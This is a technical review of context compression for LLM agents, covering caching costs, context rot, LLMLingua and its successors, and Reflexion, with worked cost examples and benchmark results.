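# Passive context compression in LLM agents: LLMLingua, Reflexion, MemGPT and threshold summaries, and their limits

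## Why agents compress their context, and what makes compression passive

A large language model (LLM) reads and writes text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. An LLM agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop with tools, such as a command line or web search, to work through a task in many steps. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the program has to resend any information it needs about the task so far each time. The model's context window limits how many tokens one call can hold. Context compression is any method that shortens the model's input by deleting text, rewriting it or moving it outside the prompt.

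### The agent loop and its bill

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model reasons about the prompt and outputs either an answer or a tool call, such as a command to run. The program runs the command, appends the tool call and its output to the prompt, and runs the model again. The cycle repeats, sometimes through hundreds of tool calls, until the model gives an answer instead. The growing record of reasoning, actions and tool outputs is the agent's history.

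Because every call resends the whole history, total input tokens grow with the square of the number of calls. If the first prompt holds P tokens and each call adds another a, the total over N calls is N × P + a × N(N − 1)/2 tokens. For example, an agent whose first prompt is 10,000 tokens and whose history grows by 2,000 per call reads 10.9 million input tokens over 100 calls, although the last prompt is only 208,000 tokens long. Over 200 calls it would read 41.8 million, nearly four times as many.

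Compaction reduces the number of tokens an agent processes by replacing the history with a summary written by a language model. Suppose the program compacts whenever the context reaches 110,000 tokens, leaving the original 10,000 tokens of instructions and a 20,000-token summary. In a run of 100 calls, this happens twice, before calls 51 and 91. The agent's own calls process 6.1 million tokens and the two summarising calls process 110,000 each, for a total of about 6.3 million, 42% fewer than without compaction.

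### What prompt caching does to the saving

The bill falls by less than that, because most of those tokens were already cheap. With prompt caching, the provider stores the computation for a prompt and reuses it when the next request begins with exactly the same text. Each prompt in an agent loop is the previous one plus a bit more, so nearly all of it matches. *Context Has a Price* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites a trace of 8,058 Claude Code and Codex sessions in which 95.6% of input tokens were cache reads. Even at a tenth of the normal input price, cache reads made up 61% of the cost by the paper's formula, against 28% for uncached input and 11% for output. Caching makes the quadratic term much cheaper but doesn't remove it.

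The match has to be unbroken from the first token. If anything changes, the provider recomputes everything after the change, including text that stayed the same. Bolin explains that this is why Codex appends a message when the working directory changes, though editing the old message would be simpler. Compaction can't avoid this recomputation because it rewrites the history. Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* recommends switching models at compaction, because the user is paying for the cache miss anyway.

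In the example, if cached tokens cost a tenth as much as fresh ones and the 10,000 tokens of instructions stay cached, compaction cuts the input bill by about 33%. The summaries add to the total bill because they are output, which costs five times as much as fresh input at the rates in Anthropic's *Pricing*. The same page puts a cache read at a tenth of the input price for most models, though it costs even less for the newest large ones. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model costs $8 per million fresh input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million cached tokens, so a cached token costs one fortieth as much as a fresh one. The table shows the example at both ratios, in millions of fresh-token equivalents. It leaves out the agent's ordinary output, which is the same either way, and the surcharge for writing to the cache.

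| | No compaction | Compaction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens read (millions) | 10.90 | 6.32 | −42% |
| Input bill, cached tokens at 1/10 | 1.28 | 0.86 | −33% |
| The same, plus two 20,000-token summaries | 1.28 | 1.06 | −17% |
| Input bill, cached tokens at 1/40 | 0.48 | 0.40 | −16% |
| The same, plus two 20,000-token summaries | 0.48 | 0.60 | +26% |

At Fable 5.2's prices, the run costs about $3.80 without compaction and $4.80 with it. Summaries of 20,000 tokens are fairly long, and many systems fill part of that space with recent messages copied word for word, which the model doesn't have to write. But in this run, compaction saves money only if the model writes fewer than roughly 7,500 new tokens per summary.

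Yang and colleagues give a general rule for when removing tokens from the prompt saves money. Suppose a program cuts B tokens with R calls still to come, and a cached token costs a fraction c of a fresh one. The cut saves c × B on each remaining call, but the S tokens that follow it lose their cached status once, at an extra 1 − c each. The cut therefore saves money when R × c × B > (1 − c) × S. For example, removing an old output of 1,000 tokens with 5,000 tokens behind it, at c = 0.1, takes 45 further calls to break even. Under this rule, large cuts made early are the most likely to save money. The rule assumes that the cut doesn't change what the agent does next, which is a strong assumption about an agent that has just lost part of its history.

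### Do models get worse as the context fills?

The other reason to compress is accuracy. A history can fit in the window and still be too long for the model to use well, an effect called context rot.

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests four open-weight models with windows of 200,000 to 256,000 tokens on tasks that need long chains of searches. As the history grew, the models increasingly gave up or gave a wrong answer that their reasoning described as unverified, long before the window was full. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, 58.2% of GLM-4.7's runs ended in one of these two ways. Telling the model to keep searching barely changed this (57.8%), but summarising the history every time it reached 32,000 tokens cut it to 1.4% and raised accuracy from 33.8% to 49.0%.

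This gain comes from persistence at least as much as from better reading. The summarised runs made more than twice as many tool calls, and 41.6% of them hit the limit of 100 turns without an answer. Xia and colleagues describe the methods as a way of getting the model to spend more effort. Their best guess is that traces of failed attempts build up in the context and make the model more likely to quit. At any given length, runs with more visible failure ended badly more often.

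Plain reading tests give mixed results. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 lose accuracy past 16,000 tokens on one long-document benchmark, and that they use evidence near the middle of the context least. But *GraphNIAH* (2026), a test of reasoning over large graphs, found no statistically significant effect of length between 200,000 and 922,000 tokens. GPT-5.6-Luna stayed between 38% and 44%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%, which could be noise or a real decline that the test was too small to confirm.

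Some studies found the opposite. In *EdgeBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 with a window of a million tokens stayed ahead of the same model with 200,000 throughout a 12-hour run, by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 at the end, even though both versions could keep notes and files outside the context. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) gave nine models the same sequences of dependent operations, with either the full history or a shortened one, and success fell faster with the shortened one. Mittal concludes that the decline comes from the number of steps, not the length of the context. The models were mostly small or old (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku) and the tasks synthetic, so I wouldn't apply the numbers to current agents, but the warning about removing an agent's own working seems fair. By contrast, *You don't need long context* (2026) found that frontier closed models kept roughly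 the same accuracy on long tasks when the context limit shrank and compaction became more frequent.

Context rot seems to be a good reason to compress context for open-weight models on long searches, but a weak one for the strongest closed models. Cached tokens are now so cheap that the best remaining reason to compress for those closed models may be the hard limit of the context window.

### What to remove, when, and how much

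*Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) separates three choices that any compression method must make, so that each can vary independently.

The choice of what to remove or rewrite is called the primitive. A program can delete the oldest messages, blank out old tool outputs while keeping the agent's reasoning and actions around them, or have a model summarise either everything or only the older part. Deleting by age keeps whatever is recent, while blanking tool outputs keeps the agent's account of what it did but loses the evidence.

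The trigger determines when compression happens. It is usually a token count, as in the example, or a number of steps, but it could also be the agent's own decision.

How much to remove is the depth, which Satish and colleagues define as

D = 1 − (target tokens / current tokens)

They count only the compressible part of the context, which excludes the system prompt and the task description. In the example, the program compresses 100,000 tokens of history to 20,000, a depth of 0.8. That is slightly deeper than usual if GitHub Copilot is typical. In a trace of 13 million Copilot sessions that Satish and colleagues cite, the median compaction removed 72.8% of the context.

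The trigger and the depth together determine how often an agent compacts. At a depth of 0.3, the example's program would be left with 80,000 tokens, reach 110,000 again after 15 calls, and compact four times in the run instead of twice. Each compaction may lose information, and each breaks the cache. Compacting more deeply frees more room but discards more at once.

### The charge against passive compression

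Compression is passive when a rule outside the agent's reasoning about the task determines its timing, its content or both. Commonly, compression starts when the context reaches a set number of tokens, and a model writes the summary. This is passive because a rule fixes the timing, even though the content is at least partly a matter of judgement.

In *Context as a Tool*, a December 2025 paper on software agents, Liu, Yang and colleagues criticize four earlier methods of managing context. LLMLingua deletes predictable tokens from a prompt, Reflexion has an agent write down lessons after a failed attempt, MemGPT moves text between the context and outside storage, and a fourth method keeps recursive summaries of long dialogues. They write that all four treat context management as a "passively triggered heuristic mechanism", and so cannot "adapt compression timing and content across different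 task phases". They instead train a model to call compression as a tool, the way it calls an editor.

A bug fix, for example, has four phases: the agent explores the repository, locates the fault, edits the code and tests the change. In the earlier example, exploration might take calls 1 to 30, locating the fault calls 31 to 45, editing calls 46 to 60, and testing the rest. During exploration, most of the history is directory listings and searches that led nowhere. Verma (2026) points out in *Active Context Compression* that an agent doesn't need to keep fifty lines of an old listing if it remembers that the configuration file isn't in the source directory. Call 45 would be a good time to compress, because the agent can then summarize its search as a file name, a function and a cause.

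The token count instead triggers compression at call 51, in the middle of the edit, when the agent needs the exact text of the function. Many coding agents edit by exact string replacement, so they can't use even a faithful paraphrase and have to open the file again. The complaint about fixed timing is that it can interrupt work in this way.

Using a fixed rule for what to keep is a separate problem, which would remain even if compression were perfectly timed. For example, a rule might always keep the ten latest tool outputs. Those are probably the right ones while the agent is locating a bug. But forty calls into testing, all ten are test logs, and the early output that revealed the bug's cause is gone.

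Liu and colleagues' sentence doesn't address whether the agent can recover what it lost, which determines how much damage a bad cut does. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent framework in which the program archives the events it compacts and the model can fetch any of them by its tag. Plain deletion keeps no such archive. In coding, the repository is a partial archive, since the agent can reread a file in a step or two, but a remark the user made once, early on, may exist only in the history.

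As a description, the charge is close to true by definition, because a fixed rule doesn't adapt. Whether this leads to more failed tasks or higher costs is an empirical question, and *Context as a Tool* has no experiment on LLMLingua, Reflexion or MemGPT that would answer it. Its baselines are an agent with no compression and one that summarises at a token threshold. Its own method still uses size as a signal. Liu and colleagues used context growth as one cue for placing compressions in their training data, along with finished subtasks, changes of strategy and recoveries after repeated failure.

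The label "passive" may not fit all of these methods. Reflexion works between attempts at a task, as Verma notes, so it can't compress at the wrong moment during an attempt. Liu and colleagues classify MemGPT as passively triggered, but Verma describes it as a system in which models manage their own memory through explicit reads and writes.

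## LLMLingua: deleting predictable tokens at a fixed rate

LLMLingua shortens a prompt by deleting the tokens that a small language model can predict most easily. Jiang, Wu and colleagues at Microsoft published it in 2023 for single prompts, which typically contain an instruction, some worked examples and a question. It builds on the old observation that natural language is redundant, so a good reader can do without many of the words.

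### Perplexity

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. If it gave probability p to the token that actually came next, that token's perplexity is 1/p. A token with probability 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, and one with probability 0.001 has a perplexity of 1,000. For a passage of n tokens, perplexity is the geometric mean of the individual values:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

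For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 have a joint perplexity of 4. Low perplexity means the model predicts the text well, and LLMLingua treats predictable text as expendable.

Selective Context, an earlier method, scores each sentence, phrase or token by −log p under a small model and drops the lowest scorers. Jiang and colleagues argue that it ignores how deleting a word changes the predictability of later words, and that the small model may assign different probabilities from the large model that reads the result. LLMLingua tries to fix both problems, and also cuts some parts of the prompt more heavily than others.

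### Dividing the budget

The caller sets an overall rate τ, the share of tokens to keep. This is one minus the depth, so a rate of 0.2 is a depth of 0.8. Worked examples (the paper calls them demonstrations) tend to repeat one another, while a missing word in the instruction or the question can change the answer. LLMLingua therefore keeps 85% of the instruction and 90% of the question by default, and the demonstrations get whatever remains of the budget:

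τ_dems = (τ × L − (τ_ins × L_ins + τ_que × L_que)) / L_dems

Each L is a length in tokens, and L without a subscript is the length of the whole prompt. For example, if the instruction has 100 tokens, the question 100 and the demonstrations 2,000 in total, an overall rate of 0.2 gives a budget of 0.2 × 2,200 = 440 tokens. The instruction takes 85 and the question 90, which leaves 265 for the demonstrations, a rate of 0.1325.

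Keeping 13% of the tokens in every demonstration would leave mostly fragments, so the program drops whole demonstrations first. The small model computes the perplexity of each one, and the program keeps those with the highest perplexity first, as long as their total length stays within k times the budget. Jiang and colleagues set k to 2, so this coarse stage keeps up to 530 tokens. With ten demonstrations of 200 tokens each, two would fit and a third would exceed the limit. The 130 unused tokens would go to the instruction and the question, which need only 25 of them to be kept in full.

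### Pruning the tokens

The program then cuts the remaining text into segments of 100 tokens and works through them in order. The small model computes each token's probability given the earlier tokens in the same segment and the compressed text of all earlier segments. The program sets a perplexity threshold for each segment from the segment's target rate and the spread of its perplexities, then keeps the tokens above the threshold and deletes the rest.

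Compressing the prompt segment by segment partly fixes the first fault of Selective Context. Suppose a name appears early in the prompt and again much later. In a single pass over the original text, the later mention looks predictable because of the earlier one. If LLMLingua has already deleted the earlier mention, the later one is harder to predict and more likely to be kept. The problem remains within a segment, where the model scores each token as if all the tokens before it in that segment will be kept.

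The paper's formula for the segments is a little ambiguous. Read literally, it applies the 0.1325 rate again to the demonstrations that survived the coarse stage, which would leave about 53 of the example's 400 tokens. But in a follow-up paper, the same group describes the token stage as cutting down to the overall target, so the example should end with roughly 265 tokens of demonstrations.

In the last component, distribution alignment, Jiang and colleagues fine-tune the small model on text that a large model generated, so that its probabilities come closer to the large model's. They need only the large model's outputs for this, not its weights.

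### The 2023 results

Jiang and colleagues tested compressed prompts on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table gives percent accuracy on GSM8K (school maths problems) and BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH (difficult reasoning tasks).

| Prompt | GSM8K tokens | GSM8K accuracy | BBH tokens | BBH accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations | 2,366 | 78.85 | 774 | 70.07 |
| One demonstration, uncompressed | 422 | 77.10 | 284 | 69.60 |
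| LLMLingua, mild | 446 | 79.08 | 288 | 70.11 |
| LLMLingua, stronger | 171 | 77.41 | 171 | 61.60 |
| LLMLingua, strongest | 117 | 77.33 | 110 | 56.85 |
| No demonstrations | 11 | 48.75 | 16 | 32.32 |

LLMLingua shortened the GSM8K prompt twentyfold, and accuracy fell by 1.5 points. Accuracy fell sharply at 25 to 30 times compression. On BBH, it fell by 13 points at only seven times compression, and Jiang and colleagues attribute most of that loss to hard tasks such as tracking seven objects as people swap them.

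The row for a single uncompressed demonstration shows that keeping one demonstration and discarding the others came within two points of LLMLingua's mild setting on GSM8K. The result at that setting owes more to redundancy among the demonstrations than to LLMLingua's choice of which tokens to delete. LLMLingua adds more at smaller sizes, where 117 tokens did about as well as the 422 tokens of an intact demonstration.

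The ablations, run on GSM8K at about five times compression, also show that accuracy depends on choosing carefully what to keep. Scoring the whole prompt in one pass instead of by segments lowered accuracy from 79.08% to 72.93%. Removing the budget controller lowered it to 73.62%, and choosing demonstrations at random lowered it to 72.78%. All three results are worse than keeping a single intact demonstration. Removing alignment lowered accuracy only slightly, to 78.62%, and replacing the 7-billion-parameter compressor with the much smaller GPT-2 lowered it by about two points.

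These results are good for the task LLMLingua was built for, but they come from models that are now several generations old and prompts that were complete before compression began.

### What the successors changed

Plain LLMLingua ignores the question when choosing which tokens to keep, which matters when the prompt contains documents instead of demonstrations. On a test with 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored between 23.5 and 30 after LLMLingua cut the prompt to a quarter of its length, depending on the position of the useful document. It scored higher, 56.1, with no documents at all, presumably because the compressed prompt was mostly noise.

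Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *LongLLMLingua*, report this failure and propose a repair. LongLLMLingua ranks each document by how well the small model predicts the question after reading it, gives the higher-ranked documents a more generous rate, and moves them to the front. Within the documents, it scores a token by the difference that the question makes:

score = perplexity of the token given the preceding text − perplexity of the token given the question and the preceding text

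A token that becomes much easier to predict once the model has seen the question is probably relevant to it. On the same test at the same compression, LongLLMLingua scored between 71 and 75, better than the original prompt in most positions. However, it must compress the documents again for every new question, which prevents caching, and it needs about twice the computation of LLMLingua.

*LLMLingua-2* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) replaces perplexity with a small classifier trained to predict which words GPT-4 would keep. The training data came from meeting transcripts that GPT-4 had compressed only by deleting words. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a word, whereas a perplexity score depends only on the text before it. LLMLingua-2 then keeps the highest-scoring words, as many as the caller's rate allows. On questions about meetings, it scored 86.9 with 970 tokens, compared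 with 67.5 for LLMLingua with 1,176 tokens and 87.8 for the full transcripts of about 3,000 tokens.

Pan and colleagues also accept part of the criticism of fixed rates. They write that a fixed ratio may not be optimal because information density varies between texts, so they let GPT-4 choose how much to cut when it made the training data. At the time of use, however, the caller still sets the rate.

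### A finished prompt and a growing history

All three versions take a text and a compression rate and return a shorter text. This is enough when the prompt is complete, because the caller can see its length, decide how many tokens to keep, and compress it once.

An agent's history grows until the task ends, but LLMLingua has no rule for when to run, so researchers who attach it to an agent have to supply one. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) and *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026), the surrounding program triggers compression, sets the token budget and protects the latest turn, while LLMLingua-2 only picks the tokens that fill the budget. *CarryOn* (2026) uses LLMLingua-2 with a fixed keep rate of 0.3, whatever the history contains. Liu and colleagues' phrase "passively triggered" therefore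 fits these programs better than it fits LLMLingua, though their complaint about content does apply to LLMLingua.

Predictability is a poor guide to what an agent will need. A log full of timestamps and memory addresses is hard for a language model to predict, so a perplexity rule tends to keep it, even though no one will use it again. Parts of a user's request not to touch the database are easy to predict, so the rule may delete them. LongLLMLingua's relevance score would help if the agent had a fixed question to score against, but the nearest equivalent is its next decision, which changes at every step.

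Compression can also damage exact strings. In a path such as src/auth/session_store.py, a model can guess the slashes and the file ending, so these are likely candidates for deletion, yet the agent can't open the file without them. In an example from the LongLLMLingua paper, compression turned "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" into "Wilhelmgen", and the large model copied the damaged name into its answer. Jiang and colleagues fix this by searching the original prompt for the string that the fragment came from and putting it back into the model's reply. An agent could repair its tool calls the same way if the program kept the uncompressed history, but they tested the repair only on question answering, where it raised plain LLMLingua's scores by two to six points.

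Compression also conflicts with prompt caching, because a program that compresses again at every step loses the cache discount every time. A prompt cut to a fifth of its length then costs a fifth of the full price, while the uncompressed prompt, if cached, costs a tenth, or a fortieth at the rates of Claude Fable 5.2. Recompressing at every step would therefore have to shrink the text more than ten or forty times to be cheaper, and accuracy on GSM8K falls off at 25 to 30 times. A program that compresses only occasionally avoids most of this loss, but it needs a rule for when to compress.

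### Speed and rate in practice

LLMLingua was introduced as a way to reduce cost and response time, with a reported speed-up of 1.7 to 5.7 times. *Prompt Compression in the Wild* (Kummer, Jurkschat and colleagues, 2026) tested such claims in more than 30,000 runs on several models and three classes of hardware. It found responses up to 18% faster when prompt length, compression ratio and hardware matched well. Otherwise, the time spent compressing cancelled the gain.

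Whether compression saves time depends largely on the software that serves the large model. With an unoptimised library, LLMLingua-2 made a 7-billion-parameter model produce its first token three to four times faster, for prompts over 2,000 tokens compressed at least fivefold. With an optimised server, compression slowed the same model down on prompts of up to 4,000 tokens. For two commercial models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, Kummer and colleagues found no reliable speedup, and compression sometimes more than doubled the time for long prompts. They suspect that commercial providers already process prompts too efficiently for compression to save time. There is therefore little reason to use LLMLingua to speed up an agent that calls a commercial model, though it can still save money.

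LLMLingua-2 compressed prompts to the requested rate at every length tested, but LLMLingua did not. LLMLingua's error was below 0.05 for prompts of 100 tokens but above 0.15 for prompts of more than 8,000, so a request to keep half of a long prompt could miss by more than 15% of its original length. Agent histories are usually longer than 8,000 tokens, and a program that compresses them to stay under a hard limit has to free a predictable amount of space.

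Quality varied by task. Summaries did not get worse at compression of up to 5.7 times. Accuracy at finding a numbered passage dropped sharply, sometimes below half, because LLMLingua-2 deleted the paragraph numbers. Performance on classification from examples fell by up to 52%. In code completion, the output drifted away from the reference even when compression removed less than a third of the prompt. An agent's history is more like numbered passages and code than a news article.

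### LLMLingua on agent tasks

Several groups have since used LLMLingua as a baseline for their own methods. Their results are direct evidence of how it performs in agents, though researchers tend to tune a baseline less carefully than their own method.

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested LLMLingua as a baseline in *ACON*, a paper on improving the instructions given to a summarising model. They used AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent completes everyday tasks, such as paying a roommate or finding a playlist, by calling the interfaces of nine simulated apps. The baseline compresses the history whenever it passes 4,096 tokens, keeping 30% of it and leaving the latest step untouched. Kang and colleagues call it LLMLingua but describe a compressor built on an encoder, which fits LLMLingua-2. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) ran both versions on the same 168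 tasks with a newer agent model, three times each. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Method | GPT-4.1 agent | GPT-5.6 Luna agent |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | 56.0 | 84.1 |
| Summary written by the model | 43.5 | 76.8 |
| LLMLingua-2 | 39.3 | 71.4 |
| LLMLingua | not tested | 39.5 |
| Recent history only | 45.8 | 53.2 |

Token deletion reduced accuracy in both studies. With GPT-4.1, LLMLingua-2 and summarization differed by seven of 168 tasks, which could easily be noise, but LLMLingua-2 completed 28 fewer tasks than the agent with no compression. Kang and colleagues used the same threshold for all the baselines, so the differences between them reflect what each method kept rather than when it compressed. None of the three ways of choosing what to keep came close to the accuracy of the full history.

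LLMLingua-2 did better with GPT-5.6 Luna, scoring 18 points above keeping the recent history and five below a summary. The original LLMLingua did far worse than LLMLingua-2, so the trained classifier matters a good deal, and a bad result for one version shouldn't count against the other. But LLMLingua-2 compressed less than summaries did, with the longest prompt in a run averaging 10,500 tokens, against 9,600 with summaries and 12,500 without compression.

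In both studies, compression hurt more on harder tasks. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent solved 97.7% of easy tasks with or without LLMLingua-2, but compression cut its success rate on hard tasks from 69.8% to 42.9%. With GPT-4.1, the success rate on hard tasks fell from 39.7% to 15.9%. Hard tasks take more steps, so they probably trigger compression more often, and the agent has to work longer from what is left. GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker agent, did about as well on average with compression (36.3%) as without it (35.7%), because gains on easy tasks offset losses on hard ones.

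Kang and colleagues found smaller losses on two other benchmarks. On OfficeBench, which tests office work across documents, spreadsheets and email, the score fell from 76.8 to 70.5. On a benchmark in which the agent searches Wikipedia to answer eight factual questions at once, exact matches were practically unchanged, at 0.363 with compression and 0.366 without, while the longest prompt shrank by 45%. This task is close to what LLMLingua was made for, since the material is prose and the answers are names and dates.

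*AGORA* (Zhang and Sun, 2026) reports the worst results. It tested LLMLingua-2 in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop, keeping a quarter of the text at every step. The average reward was zero in 10 of the 11 combinations of environment, agent model and compressor, and 0.001 in the other. Without compression, GPT-5 mini scored 0.767 in ALFWorld and 0.479 in WebShop. Retraining the compressor on agent data didn't help.

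Zhang and Sun call the cause "action-grammar destruction". These environments accept only commands in a strict format, such as the word "search" followed by a query in square brackets. The brackets and verbs are predictable, so the compressor removes them from the agent's history. It doesn't change the commands that the agent issues, but the agent presumably copies the broken commands in its history, and the environment rejects them. The explanation fits Selective Context best, because that method ranks tokens by predictability. LLMLingua-2 uses a classifier, and Zhang and Sun don't show that it removes the same tokens.

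Their general conclusion, that deleting tokens is structurally wrong for agents, goes too far. They tested 30 tasks per combination, and their count of total failures leaves out a third environment, ScienceWorld, where Selective Context kept between 49% and 69% of the uncompressed reward. LongLLMLingua did reasonably well in their tests, but mainly because it compressed the context by a factor of only 0.9 to 1.6, against a target of 4.

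Results on AppWorld were probably better because the programs there left the latest step intact, so the agent always had a correct example of its own format. Min and Chen's program also kept the first user message. A score of exactly zero seems more likely to come from a broken interface than from lost information, and protecting a few lines might well fix it. The slower decline on AppWorld's hard tasks has no such simple explanation.

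### What speaks for it

Deleting tokens has advantages over summarising them. LLMLingua-2 needs 2 to 3.25 gigabytes of GPU memory and processes 48,000 tokens in under three seconds on a data-centre GPU. It works with any large language model, including those available only through a paid API. It can't add words that weren't in the input, although deleting a "not" can still reverse a sentence's meaning.

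It also avoids the cost of the two summaries in the 100-call example, which turned a 16% saving into a 26% increase at Claude Fable 5.2 prices. A small compressor on the operator's own machine writes no billable tokens, so the 16% saving would remain, less the cost of running the machine.

This assumes that the agent takes as many steps as before, but on AppWorld it took more. With GPT-4.1, the average run grew from 16.1 steps to 24.4 under LLMLingua. The longest prompt became shorter, but one measure of the run's total computation rose by 7%. Min and Chen saw runs grow from 12.1 steps to 19.2 with LLMLingua-2. An increase this large would more than cancel a 16% saving.

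Deleting tokens is cheapest when a tool output arrives, before the provider has cached it. Kang and colleagues also tried this, compressing any AppWorld output longer than 1,024 tokens. The agent solved 32.1% of the tasks, compared with 39.3% when the program compressed the history instead. Many of the long outputs in AppWorld are lists of available functions, whose names the agent has to copy exactly.

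## Reflexion: lessons written after a failed attempt

Reflexion replaces the record of a failed attempt with a short note on what went wrong, then restarts the task. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) presented it as a way for agents to learn from trial and error by changing only the text in the prompt, without retraining the model. Saving tokens wasn't the main aim, but Liu and colleagues count it among the ways of managing context because it discards nearly all of the history.

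### The loop

Reflexion has three components. The actor attempts the task. It is often a ReAct agent, a model that alternates between writing a thought, taking an action and reading the result. The evaluator judges the attempt, sometimes only as pass or fail. After a failure, the self-reflection model reads the full record of the attempt, the verdict and any earlier reflections, then writes a few sentences on what to do differently. The program stores these sentences in a buffer, resets the environment and gives the actor the buffer for its next attempt.

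The buffer holds one to three reflections. Shinn and colleagues used three for household tasks and question answering, and one for programming. When the buffer is full, each new reflection replaces the oldest. With a buffer of three, an agent on its twelfth attempt has written 11 reflections but can read only the last three. A discovery from the second attempt is still available only if one of those three repeats it.

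The evaluator depends on the task. For HotPotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from several Wikipedia pages, the program compares the agent's answer with the correct one. For programming, the model writes up to six unit tests and runs its code against them. ALFWorld, the text game about household chores, signals only when a task is complete, so the program needs a rule for giving up. It ends the attempt and asks for a reflection in either of two cases:

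- The agent has taken the same action and received the same response for more than three cycles.
- The agent has taken more than 30 actions.

Shinn and colleagues also tried a version in which a language model judges whether the attempt has failed.

### One attempt, step by step

In one example from the Reflexion paper, an agent must examine a mug with a desk lamp. It searches the drawers, reaches desk 1, which holds both a mug and a lamp, and picks up the mug. It then starts looking for a lamp, although it has just seen one. It tries to go to desk 1, where it already is, and the game returns "Nothing happens." It moves to desk 2, which has no lamp, decides that it has found one there, and tries twice to switch it on.

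If the agent visited and opened all six drawers, it took 18 actions in total and failed the same way twice, so neither rule applies yet. Shinn and colleagues attribute the failure to "inefficient planning", their term for exceeding 30 actions, so the printed record probably leaves out some steps.

The reflection is five sentences, about 75 words. In it, the agent blames the order of its search, saying it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. That diagnosis is doubtful, because the agent had already found the lamp and lost track of it. But the agent also writes that the lamp is on desk 1 and that it plans to go there first. On the second attempt it does so, takes the mug, switches on the lamp and succeeds.

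The printed record of the first attempt ends with the agent holding the mug, two actions from finishing. The reset discarded that progress. The loss was small here, since the second attempt took only three actions, but it would be large on a task where the agent had already done hours of work.

The reset also keeps the context small. Suppose the agent from the earlier example, which starts with a 10,000-token prompt and adds 2,000 tokens per call, needs six attempts of 30 calls each. With one continuous history, it would read 34 million tokens over the 180 calls. With a reset after every 30 calls, it would read 7 million, plus about 0.35 million to write the five reflections. Each reflection replaces 60,000 tokens of history with about 100, a depth of 0.998, which is far deeper than a typical compaction.

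Some versions cut even more. In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), which uses Reflexion as a comparison method, the program shortens any observation of more than 400 characters to its first and last 200 before passing it to the self-reflection model. For a maze task, the prompt then limits the reflection to five sentences and includes a warning that the agent won't have the transcript of the failed attempt.

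### The 2023 results

On ALFWorld, Reflexion with GPT-3 completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 attempts. The baseline, which got the same resets but no reflections, stopped improving after the sixth or seventh attempt and finished about 22 points lower. On 100 HotPotQA questions, Reflexion raised the accuracy of a GPT-4 agent that searched Wikipedia from 39% to 51%, and that of a GPT-4 model given the relevant passages from 68% to 80%.

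In a HotPotQA ablation, Shinn and colleagues compared an agent that saw the record of its last attempt with one that also went through the reflection step. The reflecting agent scored 8 points higher. This suggests that a short lesson can help more than a full record, unless the reflecting agent saw the record too, which it may have, since they describe reflection as an additional pass. In that case, the result shows only that a lesson helps alongside the record. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar benefit in training, where a small model learned a simple grid game more slowly, and ended with a lower reward, when it got the raw first attempt and a generic instruction to retry instead of a structured reflection.

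The programming results, in percent of problems solved, include one loss. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short programming problems.

| Benchmark | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1 | 91.0 |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hard problems) | 60.0 | 68.0 |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1 | 77.1 |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9 | 75.4 |
| LeetCode Hard, Python (40 problems) | 7.5 | 15.0 |

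The loss on MBPP comes from the tests the model writes to evaluate its own code. Among Python solutions that passed these tests, 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. Because the wrong solutions had passed, the agent submitted them without reflecting.

An ablation on the 50 Rust problems shows how much the method depends on those tests. Reflection without tests solved 52%, less than the 60% GPT-4 solved alone, because the agent couldn't tell when its code was already right and kept making harmful edits. Tests without reflection also solved 60%, and the two together solved 68%, though each 8-point gap is just four problems.

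Shinn and colleagues also found that Reflexion didn't help starchat-beta, a weak open model, on HumanEval, where its accuracy was 26% with or without the method. On WebShop, they stopped after four attempts because the agent wasn't improving and its reflections weren't useful. They concluded that Reflexion can't solve tasks that need a lot of diversity and exploration.

### Is a lesson better than another try?

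An agent that fails and then succeeds hasn't necessarily learned anything, since a model that samples its output may succeed on a second try by chance. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving each method the same first attempt and up to six attempts in total. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. MiniWoB is a set of small web-page tasks.

| Benchmark | Model | Retry without memory | Reflexion |
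|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 88.9 |
| MiniWoB | GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9 |
| MiniWoB | GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2 |
| WebShop | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.0 | 51.0 |
| WebShop | GPT-5.4 nano | 39.0 | 55.0 |
| WebShop | GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50.0 | 46.0 |

Reflexion helped two models and hurt the third. The gain on WebShop was 16 points (95% interval 8 to 25), so its failure there in 2023 seems to be partly due to the model.

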